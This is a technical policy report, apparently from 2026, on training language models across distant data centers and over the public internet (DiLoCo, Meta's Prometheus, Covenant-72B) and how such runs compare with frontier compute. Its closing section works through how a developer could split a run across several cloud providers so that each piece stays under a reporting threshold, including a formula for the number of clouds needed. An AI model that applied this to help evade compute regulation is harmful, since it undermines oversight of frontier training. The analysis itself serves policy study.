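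Researchers disagree about whether larger models tolerate long intervals between synchronizations (H) better. Charles and colleagues tried values of H up to 300 and found that the loss rose more slowly with H in larger models. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, however, found that raising H from 100 to 1,000 had little effect on a 160-million-parameter model but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They tested longer intervals than Charles and colleagues did, and they trained the smallest model on different text, so size may not be the reason for the difference. Rahman sides with Charles and colleagues and assumes that infrequent synchronization wastes only 2% to 10% of the compute in large runs.

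Compression with error feedback costs very little. Rahman puts it at 1% for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.

Idle time depends mostly on the network links between sites. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann trained their 1.1-billion-parameter model at four sites in Canada, Finland and the United States, over links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The sites alternated between training for about 67 minutes and exchanging updates for 5 minutes, so communication took 6.9% of the time. The fastest site also had to wait for the others, even though all four used the same type of chip. According to Epoch AI, the sites in INTELLECT-1 trained for 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7 minutes, so synchronization took 16% of the time.

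Streaming DiLoCo hides this waiting only when exchanges are short. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide a much longer exchange. Every site keeps two versions of the model and trains one while the updates for the other are in transit, then swaps them. All sites apply the same update, and no update is left over from an earlier round. In tests with up to 16 replicas and 500 million parameters, this gave a lower loss than other methods that hide a whole exchange. With good links, then, idle time need not reduce efficiency much.

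### Models kept too small

Memory is a problem only for small sites. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP should train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. If each site can hold only 100 billion parameters, the developer has to train a model of that size on 17 trillion tokens to use the same compute. Researchers call this overtraining because it uses about 170 tokens per parameter, eight times the recommended ratio.

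The extra text still helps, but less than a larger model would. Rahman estimates that a model trained at seven times the best ratio of text to model size is only as good as one trained at the best ratio with 62% of the compute. At 26 times the best ratio the figure is 32%, and at 51 times it is 21%.

At 10²⁶ FLOP, the 100-billion-parameter model would need 170 trillion tokens. Thérien and colleagues put the largest existing training runs at 10 to 40 trillion tokens and cite an estimate that 300 trillion tokens of text exist, so the supply of text could also become a limit.

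Not all of this loss comes from splitting the run. Developers often overtrain on purpose, because a smaller model is cheaper to use afterward. Llama 4 Behemoth's figures, for example, come to about 100 tokens per active parameter. Overtraining also doesn't seem to make the replica penalty worse. When Charles and colleagues trained with up to four replicas at four and 16 times the Chinchilla ratio, DiLoCo did about as well relative to data parallelism as it had without overtraining. Pipeline parallelism would allow a larger model but would require compressing activations.

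### Eight large sites or thousands of small ones

A developer with eight large sites avoids most of these problems. Each site can hold the whole model, and a batch the size of DeepSeek-V3's gives each replica 8 million tokens per step. The replica penalty remains, but it was 25% at 2.4 billion parameters and shrinking, so Epoch AI's 50% is probably too high for a large model with well-chosen settings. The matched benchmark scores in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also suggest this.

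Epoch AI's rule gives 37% extra compute for the five-cloud example, while the measured overhead with four replicas was about 6%. The 100-day run would therefore take between 106 and 137 days on the same chips, plus any idle time.

These figures come from runs far smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP. Charles and colleagues' largest test with eight replicas used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 140,000 times less. Their 10-billion-parameter runs, with up to four replicas, used 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 8,000 times less. Thérien and colleagues' 16-replica run used about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP if they kept to 20 tokens per parameter.

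The losses multiply when a run is split across many small sites. Rahman estimates that with about 600 sites, averaging and infrequent synchronization leave 15% of the compute effective, and overtraining reduces this to 5%, so the resulting model is as good as one that a single site could train with 5% of the compute. There is no direct evidence for thousands of replicas, since none of these experiments used more than 128.

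Suppose a developer wants a model as good as a single-site run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce. By Epoch AI's rule, eight sites would need 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, or 1.9 × 10²⁵ each. Ten thousand sites would need 6 × 10²⁶, or 6 × 10²² each. The number of sites rises by a factor of 1,250, but each site's share falls by a factor of only about 300 because the total quadruples.

If the efficiency penalty grows as it did in the small models, adding sites eventually stops reducing the compute each site must supply. For the 178-million-parameter model, each of 32 replicas had to supply about 12% of the compute of an equally good single-site run. That share rose to 14% with 64 replicas and 19% with 128, so splitting the run across more than about 32 sites would have increased the work at every site.

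## Runs across a company's own distant data centers

The largest AI companies have trained frontier models in several buildings at once, apparently without DiLoCo. They control the cables between their sites and can make them fast enough to synchronize training at every step. The published low-communication runs use slower links and smaller models.

### From one building to several

*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, September 2024) said that the leading training clusters had reached 100,000 chips and that companies were working on clusters of more than 300,000 for 2025. It predicted that construction times, permits and electricity would bring single-site training to a breaking point. By November 2026, power and cooling limits were pushing companies to spread clusters of more than 100,000 chips across more than one data center, according to *Power and cooling limits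 push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026).

Meta has published the most detail about how it does this. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that since Llama 4, Meta has run training jobs on more than 100,000 chips across several buildings. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings because it works best over slow links. The chips exchange each layer's gradients while the backward pass works on the next layer, so most of the exchange takes no extra time. Meta keeps methods that need constant communication between chips within one part of a building.

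The links between Meta's buildings can carry a third to an eighth of what the chips on either side could send. That is enough because only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings. Nearly all messages between buildings arrive within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

Meta now wants to train on millions of chips in regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. To prepare, Li and colleagues built a test network with spools of up to 500 kilometers of fiber. They found that the best way to divide a model depends on its design. Data parallelism over the long links suits ordinary models, but a mixture-of-experts model with many experts may do better with pipeline parallelism, because data parallelism has to synchronize every expert's weights. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, data parallelism that synchronizes at every step takes 1,950 gigabits per second,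 while pipeline parallelism takes about 640, counting both directions.

Meta considers only "lossless" methods, which don't change the training calculation. Li and colleagues explain that other methods could interfere with the machine-learning team's tuning and debugging of the model. DiLoCo does change the calculation, so if the loss rose unexpectedly during a run, engineers would have to work out whether the infrequent synchronization had caused it. Comparisons of final losses don't measure this extra work.

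Meta's newest cluster, Prometheus, is in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents the cluster's first phase as part of the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus has the computing speed of 536,000 H100s and will reach 1.16 million by the third quarter of 2028. Under the assumptions of the five-cloud example, its current chips could complete 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

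The chips are in weatherproof tents, conventional data centers and colocation facilities, where a landlord provides space and power for a tenant's own machines. Meta owns the chips, so these landlords don't sell compute, and a per-provider cap might not cover them.

Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a dedicated network layer for joining chips in different data centers and regions. A summary of *Building Prometheus* puts its capacity at 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair of regions. (A petabit is a million gigabits.)

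Google and OpenAI have disclosed much less, and neither has published the distances between its training locations. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four, based on its estimate of the model's training compute and the speed of Google's chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites.

### Ordinary synchronization over 1,000 kilometers

In 2025, Nvidia tested ordinary synchronization over a much longer distance. It trained the 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 chips, split equally between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The sites are about 1,000 kilometers apart, and a signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back.

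The two sites synchronized at every step, in three stages:

1. The chips at each site add up their gradients, so that each chip ends up with the site's total for one slice of the model.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with a partner at the other site.
3. The chips at each site share the combined slices with one another.

Only the second stage uses the long-distance link, and each site sends one combined gradient instead of a separate one for every replica. Nvidia also cut the exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

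The two-site run was more than 96% as fast as the same training on 3,072 chips in Chicago. The chips reached 49% of their top speed, compared with 51% at one site. Nvidia published the result to promote its training software and did not give the bandwidth of the link.

If the chips were H100s, they could complete 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at that speed, which is above the EU's threshold. So a developer could split a run of that size between two distant sites and lose only about 4% of its speed, with no replica penalty. But both data centers belonged to Oracle's cloud business, whose records would cover the whole run.

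### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI has calculated whether ordinary synchronization could support a far larger, 10-gigawatt training run. No power plant in the United States produces that much power, so Epoch AI's design places data centers next to 23 existing gas plants in the eastern half of the country and joins them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each plant has roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare.

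Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much as the training run for Grok 4, the largest when Epoch AI published the design in 2025. Epoch AI imagines using this compute to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The main question is whether the sites could synchronize fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that the critical batch size for this run would be about 1.1 billion tokens, so training would take 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Each synchronization would have to finish in about a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5%.

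Covering the distance takes little of that time. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer in fiber, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. Sending the gradients takes longer, about 190 milliseconds, because they come to 1.15 petabits at 16 bits per parameter and the links carry 6 petabits per second. The total is a little under 220 milliseconds, so the run would take at most 105 days instead of 100. It would take less time if the sites exchanged gradients while computing, as Meta's do.

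Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But the network would cost very little compared with everything else:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fiber, mostly the work of burying it | $290 million |
| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| Racks of AI chips | $150 billion |

The fiber and switches together cost $410 million, less than 1% of the construction cost. The equipment is also improving. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) presents a Meta switch with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second, twice that of the switches in Epoch AI's design.

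With Streaming DiLoCo's settings (4-bit numbers and H = 100), a low-communication method would send about 600 gigabits per second on average over each link in the ring, one ten-thousandth of the capacity in Epoch AI's design. But the company could save at most the $410 million. If DiLoCo made training even 1% less efficient, it would waste the equivalent of $1.5 billion of chips. A company that can build a network like this therefore has little financial reason to use DiLoCo.

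Splitting a run this way also does not help a company avoid a compute threshold. The smallest of the 23 sites would supply 3% of the compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 15 times California's threshold for a whole model.

Epoch AI calls the design technically feasible but doubts that these plants would have so much power to spare for data centers. It still expects companies to build large campuses first, because they are simpler to run and because a network of sites would need workers and materials in many places. The data center company Crusoe says it has designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts.

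Smaller sites are easier to supply with power. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also worry about building power lines for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. They could more easily replace several smaller customers in different regions. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer networks of sites once they need more than 10 gigawatts, with each site using between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

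### Low-communication runs over slower links

Douillard (2026) reports that Google used Decoupled DiLoCo, its version of DiLoCo for sites that run at different speeds, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across data centers in four US regions. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centers can often provide that much bandwidth, so Google did not need to build a special network.

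The run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization, mostly because conventional synchronization works so badly over slow links. Nvidia's test lost only about 4% of its speed over a fast link. In a Google simulation with eight data centers, conventional data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84.

Training across distant data centers appeals to Google because it lets the company use spare chips wherever they are, including older ones. A company with spare chips in several regions might accept some loss of efficiency, because those chips would otherwise sit idle.

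*There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) reports a run over a much longer distance. The startup Core Automation trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters on clusters in the United States and Asia, 9,000 miles (about 14,500 kilometers) apart, connected at 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, a full 32-bit exchange would take about 80 seconds, far too long to repeat at every step, so the sites exchanged updates less often.

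Core Automation reported slightly better results than its baseline. This fits Charles and colleagues' results with two replicas, though a single site could also have used DiLoCo's outer step. If Core Automation trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the run used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one-eightieth of the EU's threshold.

Another way to make such runs cheaper might be to use less reliable fiber links. Engineers normally design long-distance links to deliver error-free data 99.999% of the time. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning What Multi Datacenter Training Needs*, simulated DiLoCo training across four sites to test how much of that reliability it needs. On a small test problem, training still worked well when each site missed 2% of the synchronizations and sent only 5 bits per number.

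Sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates a 1,000-kilometer fiber link could carry. Accepting more downtime added only another 6%. Most of the gain therefore comes from compression, which Streaming DiLoCo already uses.

Reddy also found that compression errors can build up over a long run. With 4-bit numbers, the loss was 1.8% higher than with a perfect link after 40 rounds and 86% higher after 640. The central server applied exact updates to its own copy of the model but sent rounded ones to the sites, so the copies drifted apart. The extra loss disappeared when the server applied the same rounded updates it sent. These results come from a network with only 22,000 parameters. Reddy also tested a language model with 70 million parameters, but only early in its training.

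### Smaller data centers and fiber for rent

In October 2026, the cloud company WhiteFiber began selling a service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart, which customers can use as if they were one cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). The link runs over 12 strands of dark fiber, which is cable leased without any equipment attached.

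*Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement by WEKA, which supplies the service's storage software, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits per second and its round-trip time as 0.9 milliseconds. At full speed, the link could synchronize a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about a third of a second. The same company sells the customer computing at both sites, so it can count the chip-hours at both. Shilov's *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Marvell is developing optical links for data centers that far apart.

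Some people have proposed replacing a one-gigawatt campus with forty sites of 25 megawatts each. Lorica doubts that this would solve the power problem. In a simulation of San Francisco's grid, two AI sites that together used 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. A simulated 25-megawatt site near Houston had enough power at night but almost none to spare on summer afternoons.

A 25-megawatt site is small by the power industry's standards, but by Epoch AI's figures it could hold about 127 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with the combined speed of about 23,000 H100s. That is almost exactly the speed needed in the five-cloud example to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so one such site could do the whole run.

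Electricity regulators have already faced customers that split a large project into smaller ones. Lorica describes a newly approved rule in parts of the eastern United States that counts related facilities within a mile of each other as one when their total demand reaches 50 megawatts. A similar rule for compute would need a test other than distance, since data centers on opposite sides of the world can train the same model.

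### Across competing clouds

None of these cases is a frontier run that joined the clusters of competing cloud providers. The closest is a project at three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos, which each run their own supercomputers. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how they further trained Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on scientific papers split equally among the sites. A central server combined the updates, so the laboratories shared weights but not papers.

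The laboratories used chips from different manufacturers, and the same training software worked well on both kinds. They later used the system on classified machines to train models on private data from all three sites. But all three laboratories work for the same government agency, so they had more reason to cooperate than rival companies would.

A developer using several clouds might also get different chips from each. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports that a single training job using both AMD and Nvidia chips ran at up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the chips were in one cluster. Mixing chips should be easier with DiLoCo, since only the pseudo-gradients have to be in a format that every site can read.

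The software can still waste a lot of time. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a DiLoCo run with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on LUMI and Snellius, supercomputers in Finland and the Netherlands. The run processed 55,000 tokens per second, compared with 192,000 for centralized training. Distance was probably not the only cause, because communication still took 90 to 99 seconds per round in another test with both replicas on LUMI. At 32 bits per parameter, the whole model is only 2.4 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could send in about 2 seconds.

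DiLoCo could run between clouds over ordinary business lines, but synchronizing a frontier model at every step would take dedicated fiber into each provider's data centers, which the providers would have to help install. The developer would need to reserve thousands of chips at every provider for overlapping periods. With plain DiLoCo, it would also have to trust every provider with a full copy of the weights. When something went wrong, its engineers would have to trace the fault through several companies' systems, and no provider could see the whole run.

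## Runs over the public internet and their distance from the frontier

Since 2024, several groups have pretrained language models on independent contributors' hardware, connected over the public internet. The largest of these decentralized runs, Covenant-72B, used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known frontier run and a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The first runs

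Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. Thirty companies and individuals supplied machines with eight H100s each, in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). The run started with four machines and peaked at 14, or 112 chips.

The machines used DiLoCo, synchronizing every 100 steps with 8-bit numbers. Each round took 38 minutes of computing, plus an exchange that got longer as the network spread:

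| Location of machines | Median exchange | Time computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 86% |
| All three continents | 469 seconds | 83% |

Turnover also slowed the run. Whenever a new machine joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current weights. The run could continue after losing one machine, but when four out of twelve dropped out at once, Prime Intellect went back to a saved copy. If all 112 chips had run at the measured efficiency for the full 42 days, they would have completed about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the 6 × 10²² that the run used.

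INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. Prime Intellect's next decentralized run, for INTELLECT-2, used reinforcement learning instead of pretraining.

In 2025 the startup Nous Research used DeMo to train Consilience 40B, a 40-billion-parameter model. The run used 1.2 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls it the largest distributed pretraining run up to that time. The company then ran smaller experiments and further trained an existing 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance.

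Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven tests that *Covenant-72B* reports for both models. Its MMLU score, 24.2%, was no better than guessing. The two runs differed in data and optimizer, so it's unclear how much training over the internet contributed to Consilience's low scores.

### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI organized the next large run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency. According to Templar, the project behind the run, training began on September 12, 2025, with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which amounts to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

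Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and at least 70 participants did so at some point. Each one, called a peer, trained its own replica. A round worked like this:

1. Each peer trained for 20 minutes, or 30 inner steps.
2. It compressed its pseudo-gradient and uploaded it to online storage run by the company Cloudflare.
3. A validator, a program that checks contributions, picked up to 20 of the uploads.
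4. Every peer downloaded these, averaged them and took the same outer step.

The validator tested a sample of the updates by applying each one to the model and measuring whether the loss fell. It also checked whether an update lowered the loss more on the text assigned to the peer that submitted it than on other text. If it didn't, the peer had probably copied someone else's work. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates and the validator accepted 16.9 of them.

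Participation fluctuated, and when fewer peers took part than expected, Covenant AI lengthened the training schedule by holding the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps. Progress stalled near the end, and reducing the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

SparseLoCo made the exchanges small enough for the public internet. Each peer sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, so each message was about 2 gigabytes instead of 288.

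Synchronization took an average of 70 seconds per round, so peers spent 94.5% of their time computing. *Covenant-72B* says this assumes limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The timing roughly fits if each of a machine's eight chips had that much bandwidth, for a total download speed of 4 gigabits per second. The limits can't apply to a whole machine, because uploading one message would then take over two minutes and downloading 19 would take ten.

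Covenant AI expected every peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips. At ten bytes per parameter, the model needs about 720 gigabytes of memory, 30 times what a 24-gigabyte graphics card holds. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, nevertheless describes the contributors as "anonymous miners on home internet connections" in its blog post *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*.

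Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that renting such a machine costs about $50 an hour and concludes that "almost no one can join". The batch size and the average number of accepted peers imply that the run needed roughly 5,500 rounds, or 80 days. At $50 an hour, the accepted peers' machines would have cost about $1.6 million to rent.

The table compares Covenant-72B with earlier decentralized models and with two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters. All scores come from *Covenant-72B*, which tested the models without worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower than in its own report. The compute figures use the 6ND formula.

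| Model | Trained | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Over the internet | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | One cluster | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
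| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B came close to Llama 2 70B with a little over half the compute, but this doesn't show that training over the internet is more efficient, because the two models were trained on different data. Training data has improved since Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and Covenant AI finished its run on higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics, which raised scores on the harder tests. Measuring the efficiency loss fairly would require training a second model on the same data in one cluster, which nobody has done at this size.

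### The trillion-parameter plan

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, after its founder accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network. Other participants restarted the project from its public code, and BlockEden.xyz reported that they planned to start training a trillion-parameter model in mid-to-late May. Steeves had also said, "We are going to train 1 Trillion," according to TAO Daily, a news site about Bittensor.

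With Covenant-72B's 20 peers, training a trillion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about two and a half years if every parameter were active. Training it on the 20 trillion tokens that the Chinchilla rule recommends would take about 45 years. A mixture of experts would need much less compute, but finishing in a few months would still require many more machines or far fewer active parameters.

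The project instead released a much smaller model, which has 8.6 billion parameters according to its official description, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. A contest that ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026 produced the model, rather than one synchronized training run. Contestants downloaded the current best model, trained it further on their own hardware and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current best model if its loss on the same test passages was lower by a set margin. Of the 2,163 submissions tested, 203 won.

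Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. The score is hard to interpret because dendriteholdings doesn't name the training data or say whether anyone checked it for test questions. The total compute is also unknown, because contestants chose their own data, hardware and training time. Most of them worked on submissions that lost, so even a full count of chip-hours would overstate the compute behind the final model.

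The next model in the series is still far short of a trillion parameters. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active. That version had random weights and had not started training. No trillion-parameter run on Bittensor appears to have taken place by early December 2026.

Other projects have set records for model size with very little training. The company Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, on 48 A100s in five American data centers. It divided each of three replicas among 16 chips and compressed the activations 64-fold. Training ran about 65% as fast as it would in a single data center. Cruz presents this as a cheaper way to join a run, since one A100 rents for $1.25 an hour. But the run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. It used about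 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 1/700 as much as Covenant-72B, which is far too little to show how good such a model would be.

In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-connected machines. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes a run on 128 machines with different owners, but with a model of only 3 billion parameters.

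### The gap in late 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 1,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

The real gap is probably larger. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) urges AI companies to publish how much compute they use to train each model, which they mostly don't disclose. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Meta's Prometheus cluster could do about half that many FLOP in 100 days.

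The table shows how many Covenant-style peers it would take to reach various compute totals in 100 days if each peer worked as fast as Covenant-72B's did and cost $50 an hour.

| Total | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Peers | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty) | 2.1 | 29 | $3.5 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 21 | 290 | $35 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (SB 53 and RAISE Act) | 210 | 2,900 | $350 million |
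| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 1,050 | 14,400 | $1.7 billion |

A run with a little over twice Covenant-72B's compute would therefore reach the treaty limit. Reaching the higher totals would take more replicas than anyone has tested, and results with small models suggest that much of the extra compute would be wasted. However, thresholds are based on the FLOP a run uses, regardless of how well the model performs.

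### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and the time to close a gap of G would be

t = log G / log(20/5)

in years. A gap of 1,000 would take five years to close. Epoch AI's answer, five and a half years, corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. A gap of 10,000 would take more than six and a half.

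Decentralized runs have not kept up that pace. Covenant-72B came out in March 2026, about 16 months after INTELLECT-1, and used eight times as much compute, which is about fivefold growth a year and no faster than the frontier. Growth of 20-fold in the year after Consilience would have led to a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by late 2026, with 12 times the compute of Covenant-72B. No run of that size appears to have finished, but a few large runs are too few to establish a new trend.

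Projects that train over the public internet lack chips more than anything else, and events have supported Epoch AI's view that slow connections would not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that 4-bit numbers and sparsification would allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1 to be trained over similar connections. Covenant-72B was seven times as large, and each exchange took 70 seconds, compared with about eight minutes for INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI also used the Chinchilla rule to estimate that a model eight times as large would need 64 times the compute. Covenant-72B was trained on about the same amount of text as INTELLECT-1, so it used only eight times the compute.

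### How large the networks could get

Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to judge how many chips such projects might attract. The lower ceiling comes from Folding@home, whose volunteers let their computers simulate proteins for medical research. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A training network that fast could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold.

That is generous, because it assumes the machines would lose no speed to synchronization. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a run spread over 10,000 replicas also needs six times as much compute as a single-site run to produce an equally good model, so the result would be about as good as a single-site run of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

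The larger ceiling is based on Bitcoin. Epoch AI values the network's equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI site that could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an estimate of how much people might invest, not of hardware that could switch to training, because Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that can't train AI models. Jaghouar and colleagues also cite Bitcoin as evidence that community networks could outgrow any central facility, though they say the network took 12 years to reach 10 gigawatts.

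From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as fast. It puts the speed of Templar's network, the largest it found, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but that seems ten times too high. The batch size and timing in *Covenant-72B* imply about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with 20 peers, and Folding@home is 30 times as fast as Templar's network only if this lower figure is used.

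Longer training would raise the possible increase in compute to between 50-fold and 5,000-fold. Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six more years of rapid growth. At 20-fold a year, however, compute would grow 50-fold in only 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. A network growing that fast would need five and a half years to catch up with the frontier, and it would reach even the higher limit long before then.

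The world has enough chips. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI hardware in late 2025, and its *Our latest work* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives about 41 million. One percent of those could complete 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at half their top speed. But demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so their owners have little reason to leave them idle. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a network growing 20-fold a year would have to increase its share of that capacity about sixfold every year.

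Epoch AI doubts that decentralized runs will reach the frontier this decade. It expects the largest companies to keep building data centers, which are more efficient, and to leave internet training to smaller developers. The slow growth since Covenant-72B seems to support that view.

Legal thresholds are easier to reach than the frontier because they are fixed while the frontier advances. If the compute used in the largest decentralized run grew fivefold a year from March 2026, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 and 10²⁶ in mid-2029. At that rate, a run should have passed 10²⁴ around September 2026, but none is known to have done so.

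## Could a run be split so that each piece stays under a threshold?

A developer trying to stay under a limit would work differently from the groups that train over the public internet and publish what they do. It would pay for data-center chips instead of waiting for volunteers, and it would use as few sites as it could, since every extra site wastes compute. It might rent from several clouds so that its use of each stays under the limit, or use its own hardware, which no cloud provider sees.

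### The compute-structuring argument

The word "structuring" comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer who wants to avoid a report may make several smaller deposits, perhaps at different banks. Heim et al. and Seferis and Fist both compare this to a developer splitting a training run among cloud providers.

Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training has made one form of compute structuring "significantly more feasible than before". A malicious developer could divide a run into smaller workloads, each below the threshold, and train them in parallel at different clouds. DiLoCo makes this practical because the clouds need to synchronize only once every few hundred steps. Kryś and colleagues don't know how likely anyone is to try it. They also stress that the new methods change how a developer can use its chips but don't reduce the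 number it needs.

Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but ten replicas usually produce a worse model than a single site would with the same total compute. A piece of a split run may also stand out more than a $9,000 deposit, because banks take such deposits every day but few customers rent thousands of AI chips for months. Heim and colleagues expect that only a small number of customers at any one cloud provider will have access to enough compute to train a frontier model.

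### One run at eight clouds

Suppose a law makes cloud providers report any customer that uses more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (No such law exists.) A developer wants a model as good as a single site could train with 10²⁶ FLOP. If splitting the run wasted no compute, five providers could supply 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and none would have to report the developer.

But replicas that rarely synchronize learn less from the same compute. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a run with eight replicas needs 1.5 times as much compute as a run at a single site, which raises the total to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Eight clouds would each supply about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the cap, while seven would each have to supply about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over it.

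The same rule gives the number of clouds for other runs. If a single site would need C FLOP, then n sites need C × n^0.195 in total, because 8^0.195 is 1.5. Each piece stays under a cap of T if

n ≥ (C/T)^1.24

The table applies this to a cap of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

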